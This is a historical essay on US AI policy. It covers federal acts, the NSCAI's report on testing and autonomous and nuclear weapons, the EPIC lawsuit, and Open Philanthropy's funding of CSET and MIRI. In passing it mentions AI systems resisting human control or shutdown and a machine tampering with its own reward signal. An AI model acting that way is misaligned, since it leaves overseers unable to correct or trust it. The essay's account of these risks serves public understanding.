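Voluntary guidance can carry more force when laws refer to it. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes state legislatures that point companies towards NIST's framework or a similar international standard. Suppose a state gives companies some legal protection if they follow the framework. A company that uses software to screen job applicants then has a strong reason to keep records of its testing in case a rejected applicant sues, even though NIST does not require it to.

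In 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to require federal agencies to use the NIST framework. The bill was needed because the 2020 act had demanded so little of agencies, but Lieu could write it quickly since NIST had already done the technical work.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The National AI Initiative Act did not mention society-scale catastrophe. In 2022, Rob Portman and Gary Peters, the leading members of the Senate committee responsible for homeland security, introduced a bill about catastrophes, including those AI might cause. Portman had co-founded the Senate AI Caucus, and Peters had been the senior Democrat at the 2016 hearing.

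The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm human civilisation, or set it back, on a global scale. Both definitions cover outcomes from any cause, so Congress could ask for an assessment of the danger without first deciding whether AGI was possible.

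The act covers severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden changes to the climate, and threats from emerging technologies, whether deliberate or accidental. AI falls under the last category. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate an assessment of these risks over the next thirty years and report to Congress on it every ten years. They must also plan how to provide for people's basic needs after a catastrophe.

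Grouping AI with other catastrophic risks had an advantage for those who worried about it. In 2016 the Niskanen Center had objected that nobody had quantified the risk from advanced AI. The act calls for experts to estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much harm it would do. This is difficult for AI, but governments already plan for nuclear war, where such estimates are also difficult.

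The disadvantage was that the responsible agencies specialise in emergencies. Stores of food and a plan for distributing them could save many lives after a supervolcano erupts, but they would be much less useful against an AI system that was resisting human control, because nearly all the work that could help has to happen before the system is running. The act gives the two officials no authority over the companies that might build such a system.

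Congress included the act in the NDAA for fiscal year 2023, which President Biden signed in December 2022. The measures below that became law all passed as parts of larger bills, and none of them placed a safety duty on private AI developers.

| Measure | Content relevant to safety | Fate | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUTURE of AI Act, 2017 | Defined AGI and asked for advice on it, but listed no safety topic | Died in committee; a 2020 version cleared Senate Commerce but went no further | None |
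| SELF DRIVE and AV START Acts, 2017 | Product safety of driverless cars | The House passed the first; the second never reached a full Senate vote | None |
| Section 238 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019 | Defined AI; required ethical and legal guidance for military AI | Law, August 2018 | Binding on the Defense Department |
| National AI Initiative Act | Trustworthy AI, advice on progress towards AGI, and NIST's framework | Law, January 2021, inside the NDAA | Binding on agencies; the framework is voluntary for everyone |
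| NIST testbed amendment | Study of failures, malfunctions and attacks | Law, August 2022, inside the CHIPS and Science Act | Permits testbeds without requiring them |
| Advancing American AI Act | Federal agencies' own use of AI, with section 238's definition | Law, December 2022, inside the NDAA | Binding on federal agencies |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Assessment of catastrophic and existential risks, including those from emerging technologies | Law, December 2022, inside the NDAA | Requires officials to assess and plan |

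## The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018, in the same defence act that defined AI for the Pentagon. Until October 2021, its fifteen members advised Congress and the president on how to use AI for national security and stay ahead of China. Their final report, published in March 2021, also addressed some AI safety questions, including how to test AI systems and whether a machine should ever be able to launch a nuclear weapon.

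### From Stefanik's bill to law

Elise Stefanik was well placed to start a commission because she chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on emerging threats. When she introduced her bill, she said the United States had to become the world leader in AI for its security and its economy, according to FedScoop.

The bill she introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives directed the commission to consider how "to advance the development" of AI. It listed nine subjects, beginning with competitiveness and ways to keep a technological lead. Risk came sixth and covered only military uses of AI, including "escalation dynamics", or how a small clash can grow into a larger war. Ethics came seventh, and data protection came last.

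Congress later changed the ninth subject. NSCAI's *Preface* summarizes the law with a list that ends with the future evolution of AI and no longer includes data protection. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), Congress also apparently meant the act's definition of AI to cover AGI as well as narrow systems. The commissioners were therefore free to study much more capable machines but had not been instructed to do so.

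Stefanik's bill had eight cosponsors, five Republicans and three Democrats. It never received its own vote, and the House of Representatives' last action on it was to send it to another subcommittee on 22 May. Congress instead put the commission into the defence bill as section 1051. The American Institute of Physics noted that President Trump signed the act at Fort Drum, an army base in Stefanik's district.

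Under her version, the defence secretary and the leaders of the two armed services committees would have chosen all eleven members. Joni Ernst's Senate version and the final law both called for fifteen. The defence secretary picked two, according to Inside Defense, and the commerce secretary picked one. The chairs and senior minority members of six congressional committees picked one each, which gave members outside the defence committees a stake in the result. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, chose Mignon Clyburn, a former communications regulator, according to Multichannel News' *Mignon Clyburn Named to Artificial Intelligence Commission*.

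### Commissioners and staff

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. The vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a group that campaigns for privacy and open government, lists the employers of the other thirteen:

- **Technology companies:** Safra Catz (Oracle), Andy Jassy (Amazon Web Services), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) and Andrew Moore (Google Cloud)
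- **Research organisations and universities:** Steve Chien (Jet Propulsion Laboratory), Ken Ford (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition), José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University), William Mark (SRI International) and Jason Matheny (Center for Security and Emerging Technology)
- **Investment firms:** Chris Darby (In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of the intelligence agencies) and Gilman Louie (Alsop Louie Partners)
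- **Former officials:** Clyburn and Katharina McFarland, who had overseen weapons buying at the Pentagon

Chien, Horvitz and Moore had testified at Ted Cruz's 2016 hearing, and Horvitz, Moore and Matheny had taken part in the Pittsburgh workshop. So several commissioners knew the technical case for safety research well before Congress appointed them. No commissioner came from a civil rights organisation or from any of the nonprofits that had written to the White House about superintelligence.

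The members had other jobs, so the staff under executive director Yll Bajraktari did much of the work. NSCAI's *Staff List* names 29 people in research and analysis, including serving military officers. In NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanked federal agencies for lending people and thanked congressional staff for working closely with the commission. Matthew Gentzel, one of the directors of research, has also been a policy researcher with OpenAI, according to *Matthew Gentzel*, a profile by Longview, the philanthropic organisation where he now handles grants on nuclear weapons.

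The commission also used outside contributors, including William Scherlis, who had organised the public day of the Pittsburgh workshop, and Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who specialised in autonomous weapons. In January 2021 Scharre and Horowitz published a paper on how rival militaries could reduce the risks of AI, and the commission cited it in March when it proposed an agreement on encounters between autonomous military systems. Here the documents show how a specialist's idea entered an official recommendation, but for most of the ideas in this history the only evidence of influence is similar wording.

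### Testing and reliability

The commission made its main argument for safety in chapter 7 of its 16-chapter report. The official summary, NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, says that if AI systems often fail or behave unpredictably, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them", and Congress will not fund them. The organisers in Pittsburgh had said much the same about industry. The argument suited a commission that wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, because it made safety a condition of faster adoption.

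The commissioners described AI systems as brittle near the limits of their competence and said it was hard to tell in advance where those limits lay. For instance, a program trained to spot tanks in desert photographs might fail in snow, and its operators might not know how much snow would cause the failure. The commissioners concluded that the tests used for older military systems were not sufficient and that AI needed "an entirely new type" of test.

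They recommended several remedies:

- more federal research on making AI secure, robust and easier to interpret
- system designs that check the data passing between components and limit the damage when one fails
- testing that continues throughout a system's life
- standards, performance metrics and tools from NIST, which it would update regularly
- a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every agency critical to national security
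- audits, a review process for the riskiest systems, and a way for staff to report irresponsible development

The commission also wanted Congress to require risk and impact assessments from agencies such as the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). These proposals covered the government's own use of AI, so a company training a very capable model for commercial customers would have had no new duty under them.

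### Autonomous and nuclear weapons

The fourth chapter, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, supports autonomous weapons, provided that their makers have designed and tested them properly and a human has authorised their use. Once a commander approves an attack on a target, the weapon may complete the later steps by itself. How often it should need further approval depends on the setting. A weapon that spends a long time in a city, where conditions change quickly, may need approval more often than one operating underwater.

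The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons for three main reasons. Governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance unless inspectors examined the code inside each country's weapons. Russia and China would probably sign a treaty and then ignore it, leaving only law-abiding countries under pressure to obey it.

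The second reason is the strongest, but it depends on the state of the technology. The commission accepted this and asked the Defense and Energy Departments to develop verification methods. A weapon might, for example, keep authenticated records of its operations, which inspectors could check if they suspected a violation. The commission left open the possibility of binding limits once such methods existed.

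The commissioners were less consistent about American testing. In the chapter on weapons, they judged that existing Defense Department procedures could ensure that the country fielded safe and reliable autonomous weapons. Three chapters later, they called for a new kind of testing because the old kind was inadequate. The two views are compatible, since a department can strictly require testing without yet knowing how to test well. The chapter on weapons refers readers to the later one, but someone who read only the earlier judgment would probably feel more reassured than the technical discussion justifies.

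The commission asked the government to declare that only human beings could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to say the same. American policy already required the president's explicit authorisation, so the pledge would require little change. The commission argued that Russian and Chinese pledges would help even though nobody could verify them, because a government that believes its rivals have not automated their launch systems has less reason to automate its own. Russia had reportedly once installed an automated launch system, known as "dead hand".

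The pledge covered only the final decision. The commissioners thought AI should help with early warning, for example by combining readings from several sensors to filter out false alarms. If a president has ten minutes to respond to a machine-generated warning, a formal power to refuse may offer limited protection.

The commissioners were also concerned that two countries' autonomous systems might interact in ways neither side expected and escalate a conflict before people could intervene. They suggested "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop the systems from escalating further without human approval. They used a 1972 agreement intended to prevent accidents between warships at sea as their model for rules on encounters between such systems.

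AGI does not appear in this chapter or in the official summary of the chapter on testing. JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the Defense Department, had earlier rejected the idea that AGI was a realistic threat to humanity, according to ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. The NSCAI most closely studied the dangers from unreliable machines and hostile governments, and gave much less attention to the danger of a machine that competently pursued the wrong goal.

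### The spending requests

NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* makes it possible to compare the commission's safety requests with its other requests.

| Request | Amount |
|---|---|
| Civilian AI research | $2 billion in fiscal year 2022, doubling each year to $32 billion in 2026 |
| Defence AI research | $8 billion a year |
| Grants for making computer chips | $15 billion in total |
| Technology for intelligence agencies | $1 billion a year |
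| AI testbeds at NIST | $25 million a year |
| Responsible AI officials and their staff | $21.5 million a year |
| Independent testing centres | $1.2 million a year |
| Verifying arms control and preventing the spread of autonomous weapons | No figure |

The three funded safety items come to $47.7 million a year. The commission proposed spending about $210 on AI research for every dollar on these items in 2022, and about $840 by 2026. This comparison probably understates the money for safety, because agencies could have spent part of their research budgets on robustness and testing, as the commission urged. But the table doesn't reserve any of that money for them.

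In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work described $40 billion for AI research as "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. They compared this spending with the interstate highway system. Some of the safety work would have been cheap even if agencies had taken it very seriously, since an official who reviews AI projects costs far less than a chip factory. Low cost can't explain why research on verification, which the commission considered necessary for any future treaty, had no budget.

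### What happened to the recommendations

Before its final report, the commission sent Congress an initial report in July 2019 and interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* has an appendix of legislative language that committee aides could copy into the defence bill. The commissioners later said that Congress had adopted several of their proposals in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021.

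The nuclear recommendation had the clearest result. The commission had asked for a statement in the Defense Department's next Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out nuclear weapons policy. In the review, published in October 2022, the department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The commission may not have caused this, because the promise largely restated existing policy. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commission had also wanted the United States to discuss AI with Russia in an existing security dialogue, but the United States suspended the two countries' strategic talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

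The recommendation on standards and metrics led to slower and less complete results. Congress ordered NIST to write its risk management framework two months before the commission's final report, so the report cannot have prompted that order. The commission also wanted measures of how far an agency could trust a particular system. In a 2025 outline for a standard on testing AI, NIST said methods were changing too quickly for its draft to prescribe particular ones.

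In September 2022 an Army research board held a three-day workshop on the problem, and the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) describes the workshop. Air Force leaders separately asked the National Academies to study how to test AI under operational conditions, and the resulting report quoted the commission's finding on the subject.

None of the AI laws Congress passed through 2022 set up the proposed independent testing centres. The centres would have let outsiders, who have less reason to overlook a system's faults than the agency that bought it, test national security systems that could affect people in the United States. The cost of $1.2 million a year is unlikely to have been the obstacle. Agencies may have been unwilling to show secret systems to outsiders, though this is a guess.

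### The Defense Department's principles

The Defense Department was developing its own rules at the same time. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI, based on a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group that Schmidt also chaired.

- **Responsible:** People must use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for the AI they develop and use.
- **Equitable:** The department must take steps to minimise unintended bias.
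- **Traceable:** Staff must understand how a system works, and its methods and data must be open to audit.
- **Reliable:** Each system must have well-defined uses, and the department must test it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** People must be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The last principle resembles interruptibility, which Nick Bostrom had proposed to the White House as a research topic in 2016. The department made it a design requirement. In 2020, an engineer could probably meet that requirement for a drone or a logistics program with ordinary controls, but the principle includes no method for meeting it in a system that can anticipate what its operators will do.

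The department could adopt the principles without a vote in Congress and add them to its existing procedures. A 2012 directive required senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. In January 2023 the department revised the directive to require that AI in such weapons be consistent with the principles. But the department mostly judges its own compliance, and a later secretary can change the policy.

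The NSCAI cited the principles as one reason to trust American procedures. It relied partly on the work of another panel with the same chair, so the two panels' agreement is weaker evidence than it might appear.

### The EPIC lawsuit

The full commission met five times in its first year, received more than 100 briefings, and opened none of its meetings to the public. EPIC asked for the commission's records and access to its meetings, and sued in September 2019.

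The case depended on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release existing records on request. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers. The government first argued that the Freedom of Information Act did not apply because the commission was not an agency. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument in December 2019 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (McFadden 2019). The government then argued that the commission could not be an advisory committee because it was an agency.

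McFadden rejected that argument too in June 2020. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, he compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god with two faces, because it had to release past records and announce future meetings. The government had also claimed an exemption for committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden answered that the commission was temporary and that all its members "have day jobs".

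The commissioners used their final report to respond to the charge of secrecy. They said they had held five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, released more than 2,500 pages under the Freedom of Information Act and posted 700 pages of drafts for comment. That is a good record for a body dealing with national security, but they presented it as their own commitment to transparency and did not mention the lawsuit. EPIC credits the court's order for the public meetings. The commission had already sent Congress its first two reports by the time of the June ruling.

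The two sides settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021). EPIC welcomed several of the final recommendations, including the risk assessments and a task force to consider legal restrictions on AI. But it had asked for binding limits that Congress could enact immediately, and it accused the commission of delaying them.

### Industry members and the race with China

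Four commissioners worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all sold cloud computing to the government. The commission recommended a $100 million annual fund to speed up the Pentagon's purchases of commercial AI, and Schmidt and Work called for shared access to cloud computing. Both proposals could have brought these companies business. The records released to EPIC showed that Schmidt filed a 38-page ethics disclosure, which suggests that his interests were extensive.

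The commissioners described themselves as a diverse group that had reached consensus after consulting civil society, academics and government as well as companies. Schmidt and Work also said they worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to make the largest breakthroughs, and they wanted public research money to spread that ability more widely. A practical argument for including people from industry is that many of those who understood large AI systems worked for the companies that built them, so a commission without them would have known less. Commercial interests may still have influenced the recommendations, and this would be easier to judge if the early meetings had been public.

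A separate criticism is that talk of a race with China discourages caution. Schmidt and Work wrote that "we should embrace the AI competition" because it would speed up innovation, and that the United States had to win. Officials who believe a rival is about to overtake them will see a test that delays a system by six months as a danger. The commission's own chapter on weapons supports this criticism, warning that countries may feel pressure to field "new and untested systems" and to choose designs that react so fast that people have little time to oversee them.

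The commission answered that the race already existed, because China planned to lead the world in AI within a decade and American restraint would not stop it. Reliable systems would also be more useful to soldiers, so careful testing could help the country win. The commissioners wanted to discuss accidents with Russia and China while competing with them, much as the superpowers had during the Cold War. In the 1970s the United States had given the Soviet Union technology to prevent the unauthorised arming of nuclear weapons.

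This answer is persuasive where safety and military performance go together, as with a missile that must hit the right target, but weaker where safety means waiting. The commission didn't propose a point at which the United States should slow down if its testing methods fell behind its research, and its budget would have increased research funding much faster than dedicated funding for testing.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, extended the argument about China to AGI. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to MeriTalk.

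## The specialist organisations and their funding

Jason Matheny, one of the NSCAI's fifteen commissioners, also ran the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University. Nearly all its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, also funded most of the other organisations that warned American officials about losing control of AI.

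### From MIRI to the Washington think tanks

Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the development of AGI. In 2005, its staff began working on the danger that AGI might wipe out humanity. Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in the mid-2000s and exchanged ideas with MIRI's members on mailing lists for more than a decade.

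Both organisations had close ties to transhumanism, which welcomes the prospect of people using technology to become more than human. The community around MIRI later called itself rationalist. It gathered on the blog LessWrong and liked to settle questions, including ethical ones, by calculation. In the 2010s effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, became the main influence on the field and brought it large donors.

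Campos and Schiff report the criticism that only a minority of people at MIRI and FHI had a background in technical AI research. This probably hurt both organisations in Washington. An official who had doubts about MIRI could consult AAAI, the AI researchers' professional society, which was openly sceptical about superintelligence.

In 2015 Elon Musk helped start OpenAI and gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute (FLI), co-founded by the MIT professor Max Tegmark. Influence then shifted towards people such as Dario Amodei, who thought the technical problem was less hopeless than MIRI did and expected AI to improve gradually. Gradual progress would give governments time to learn from smaller failures, so these people had more reason to advise them.

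| Organisation | Founded | Funding | A documented contact with government |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | Private donors, later Open Philanthropy | Two responses to OSTP, 2016 |
| FHI | Mid-2000s | Included Open Philanthropy from 2017 | Bostrom's response to OSTP, 2016 |
| CNAS | 2007 | Many donors, including Open Philanthropy from 2017 | The NSCAI cited a paper by Scharre and Horowitz, 2021 |
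| FLI | 2014 | Musk, and Open Philanthropy from 2015 | Richard Mallah's talk at the Pittsburgh workshop, 2016 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Technology investors, and Open Philanthropy from 2017 | Testimony at four hearings, 2016 to 2019 |
| CSET | 2019 | Almost entirely Open Philanthropy | Advice to Congress on two defence acts and an intelligence act |

FHI's governance researchers formed a group called GovAI, which studied how governments and companies might manage advanced AI. Its leading figure, Allan Dafoe, first received support from Open Philanthropy while he was at Yale.

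The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American research group, worked on similar subjects. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which covers 2015 to 2020, lists 37 grants, none of them to the institute. It lists none to MIRI either, because Open Philanthropy paid for MIRI's technical research rather than for policy work.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid for policy work

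In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, explained its interest in AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He judged a cause by its importance, how much others neglected it, and whether money could help. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changed the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, would arrive within 20 years. He thought people might misuse it, or it might cause a catastrophic accident while pursuing a badly specified goal.

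That October, the White House called human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years. The two forecasts were similar, though they concerned slightly different things. The White House concluded that the prospect should have little effect on current policy, but Karnofsky weighed the low probability against the size of the possible loss and decided to give the subject more of his senior staff's time than any other cause.

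Karnofsky's biggest doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so early. He came to think that researchers could already study problems such as a machine tampering with its own reward signal, and that foundations were good at supporting a young field for many years.

Policy work carried an extra difficulty, because a successful grant might make things worse. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the essay that contains the list of 37 grants, calls this "sign uncertainty". Tighter American regulation might prevent a catastrophe, for example, or it might push AI development towards countries with lower safety standards. He illustrates the cost with two hypothetical grants of $1 million each:

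- **No risk of harm:** The grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of producing nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 per unit.
- **Some risk of harm:** The chance of 100 units of benefit is still 40 percent, but there is also a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of damage. The expected benefit is (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, at $50,000 per unit.

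The risky grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but each unit of good now costs twice as much. Open Philanthropy could accept many grants that achieved nothing if a few succeeded spectacularly, but it could accept far fewer that did harm. It therefore mostly funded research, training and advice, and few campaigns for particular laws.

Muehlhauser's example of what such work could achieve came from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and nobody knew who would control its nuclear weapons. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, had paid for a study of the danger. Carnegie's president arranged for one of the researchers, Ash Carter, to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter stayed behind with their aides to draft a bill. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads.

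In Kingdon's terms, the Soviet collapse had already opened a policy window when Carter arrived with his proposal. AI policy researchers in 2019 had no comparable crisis, so they could prepare proposals and build contacts but had little control over when Congress would want either.

Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, also worried about regulating too soon. When it launched CSET, it listed the risk that the centre might draw "premature regulatory attention" to AI, and it thought heavy government involvement could be harmful at that stage. It was not paying anyone to demand a licensing system for AI developers. Its caution was consistent with the requests MIRI and OpenAI had made to officials since 2016, which were mostly for research and measurement.

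### The grants, and the $97 million figure

The amounts below come mostly from the records of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which is Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million | 3 years |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years |
| CSET, founding grant | January 2019 | $55 million | 5 years |
| MIRI | 2019 | $2.65 million | 2 years |
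| MIRI | April 2020 | $7.7 million | 2 years |
| CSET, general support | January 2021 | $8 million | Not given |
| CSET, general support | August 2021 | $38.92 million | 3 years |
| CSET, biosecurity | August 2021 or later | $3.33 million | 3 years |
| CNAS, military AI | September 2021 | $101,187 | 18 months |

The OpenAI grant gave its funder some influence over OpenAI. Under the grant's terms, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw the organisation's work on safety and governance (Good Ventures, *OpenAI — General Support*).

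MIRI remained small. Its 2020 grant included $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover about 60 percent of its spending over two years, which implies a budget of roughly $7.3 million a year, compared with the $11 million a year that CSET received from its founding grant alone.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts Open Philanthropy's support for CSET between 2019 and 2021 at $97 million. Open Philanthropy's records give a higher total. The founding grant, recorded in its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, and the two later general support grants come to $101.92 million. Its biosecurity research grant raises the total to $105.25 million.

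The newspaper probably left out the $8 million grant of January 2021, since the other three add up to $97.25 million. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, a report in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, supports this. Its $42 million matches the August and biosecurity grants combined, and adding the founding $55 million gives $97 million. The money was meant to last until 2025, so neither total shows what CSET spent in its first three years.

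CSET had a few other donors. The largest recorded contributor among them is probably the Hewlett Foundation, which gave $2 million in November 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity, including the risk of accidents in cyber operations (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*). It gave another $3 million in March 2022.

### How CSET worked

Open Philanthropy created CSET partly to change how security officials thought. It agreed with Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, who had argued in the CNAS report *Technology Roulette* that officials focused too much on staying ahead of rivals. A technological lead does not prevent accidents or what Danzig called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than any one part of it, as when the military technology of 1914 helped turn a crisis into a world war.

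Matheny suited this plan because intelligence and defence officials already trusted him, and Open Philanthropy considered him unusually attentive to the dangers of new technology. Open Philanthropy warned that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He took a White House post in early 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.92 million that August.

CSET mainly offered officials facts they could not easily get elsewhere. After three years, it had 53 full-time staff and had produced 165 reports. It had also translated 357 Chinese and Russian documents, many requested by its analysts or outsiders. One set of translated articles described 35 technologies that China could not make for itself.

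The translations and data sometimes showed that American fears were exaggerated. In 2019 people in Washington were repeating an estimate that China spent $70 billion a year on AI research. CSET's analysts found that the figure was probably about ten times too high, and the White House later cited their work. Mark Lewis, a former defence research official, recalled colleagues summing up CSET's message as "China is not 10 feet tall".

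CSET researchers also found that more than 90 percent of foreign students who finished AI-related doctorates in the United States were still there a year later, and more than 80 percent after five years. These figures were evidence against the claim that foreign students simply took American knowledge home, and CSET used them to support changes to immigration law.

CSET's research on computer chips may have had the largest consequences. In 2018 Jack Clark had told Congress that export controls did not really apply to AI. CSET's analysts pointed out that governments could control the machines that make advanced chips, particularly those that print circuits with light, because China depended on the United States and its allies for them. American restrictions would work only if countries such as the Netherlands and Japan joined them.

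CSET's staff then presented these findings to officials in person. They gave their 200th briefing in May 2020, sixteen months after the centre opened, an average of about three a week. Committees invited them to testify a dozen times in the centre's first three years.

#### How much of it concerned safety

By February 2022, CSET had filed roughly seven reports under "AI safety" on its website, about 4 percent of its output. Four were short introductions for people without technical training. They divided safety problems into robustness (whether a system copes with unfamiliar conditions and attacks), assurance (whether people can understand and check what it is doing), and specification (whether its goal is what its designers meant).

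The other three dealt with safety among rival powers, trends in safety research, and accidents. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) warned that machine learning could fail unpredictably and that the harm would grow as it spread to hospitals, power plants and weapons.

The 4 percent figure is rough, and CSET may not have labelled every relevant report. Its category was also narrower than AI safety as defined here, which includes misuse. CSET's researchers, for instance, tested whether OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write disinformation and found it effective at a range of such tasks, especially when a person worked with it. Even counting such studies, CSET clearly devoted far more effort to China, chips and the workforce.

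That balance may have been deliberate, since an official who came to CSET for data on chips might also learn about AI accidents. But it risked undermining Open Philanthropy's plan, because the foundation wanted officials to think less about technological superiority, and much of CSET's work helped them measure it better.

### Attention, text and people

An outside organisation can influence government in at least three ways. It can get officials to consider a subject, get its ideas or wording into an official text, or see its staff take government jobs.

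MIRI and FLI mostly won attention. Their warnings did not change White House policy in 2016, but officials felt obliged to discuss superintelligence and explain why it should have little effect on policy. OpenAI's policy staff won similar attention in Congress by testifying. They plausibly influenced the decision to give NIST a larger role, but this is unproven. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, ran AI seminars for congressional staff and some members, and Open Philanthropy funded the center three times between 2018 and 2020.

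CNAS probably influenced an official text through the paper by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, which the NSCAI cited. Open Philanthropy made two grants to CNAS in 2020 for work by Scharre, but it is unclear whether the grants funded the paper. In September 2021 the foundation gave CNAS $101,187 for a working group on the risks of military AI, with experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*.

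CSET influenced government through its publications and its people. By its third anniversary, nineteen of its former staff and students had moved into public service, several of them into posts with direct access to AI policy.

#### Testing two claims about wording

The White House documents of 2016 allow a direct comparison with what the specialists had asked for. Bostrom's response in July proposed four research topics, and the official texts released in October include three of them:

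- **Scalable oversight and reward hacking:** The National Science and Technology Council quoted both, but as part of the list in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so it could have taken them from there without reading Bostrom.
- **Value learning:** The federal research plan called for methods by which a system could infer what its users value. This is a close match in substance, though other researchers had been working on the problem too.
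- **Interruptibility:** Neither the council's list of problems nor the plan's paragraph on long-term safety includes it.

The council's recommendations most closely matched AAAI's call for a field of AI safety engineering. AAAI was a professional society that dismissed fears of superintelligence, and officials may have found the idea easier to accept from it than from people who held those fears.

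The council cited a paper that MIRI counts as its own, on the errors in famous predictions about AI. The citation is firmer evidence than similar wording because it shows that somebody drafting the report knew of the work. But the paper was about forecasting, and the council did not adopt MIRI's view of the danger.

CSET reports that its findings on chips went into the CHIPS for America Act, which Congress passed as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, and that congressional offices had asked for its recommendations. Those requests are stronger evidence of influence than similar wording would be. But CSET does not identify any clause that its staff wrote, and American chip makers had their own reasons to lobby for the same subsidies. The act was about manufacturing, so even if CSET's account is right, it shows a safety-minded funder influencing industrial policy rather than AI safety policy.

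### Dependence on one funder

By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given about $330 million to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Campos and Schiff say that the importance of this money is hard to overstate, and that it let the foundation spread its strategic preferences through the field. They also cite other scholars who describe AI safety as a "near-monoculture". *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) argued that lawmakers needed to hear from people "outside this bubble".

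The links were personal as well as financial. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and was then affiliated with GovAI while living in Beijing. Open Philanthropy noted with approval that Matheny broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. A congressional aide who heard similar advice from OpenAI, CNAS and CSET might have thought the three opinions were independent, without knowing that Open Philanthropy had funded all three organisations.

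Ted Cruz has made a different accusation, that the money served a commercial interest. Moskovitz was a major investor in the AI company Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. In 2024 Cruz named him in letters complaining that people with ties to such donors were shaping federal policy for their benefit. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

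Open Philanthropy founded CSET in 2019, before Anthropic existed, so the investment cannot explain that decision. The investment is a more serious concern for the grants of August 2021 and for anything the recipients later said about regulating AI companies. The Washington Examiner itself cautions that ties to CSET do not show that its donors dictated anyone's opinions, because donors often choose people who already agree with them. Choosing recipients this way can still narrow a debate.

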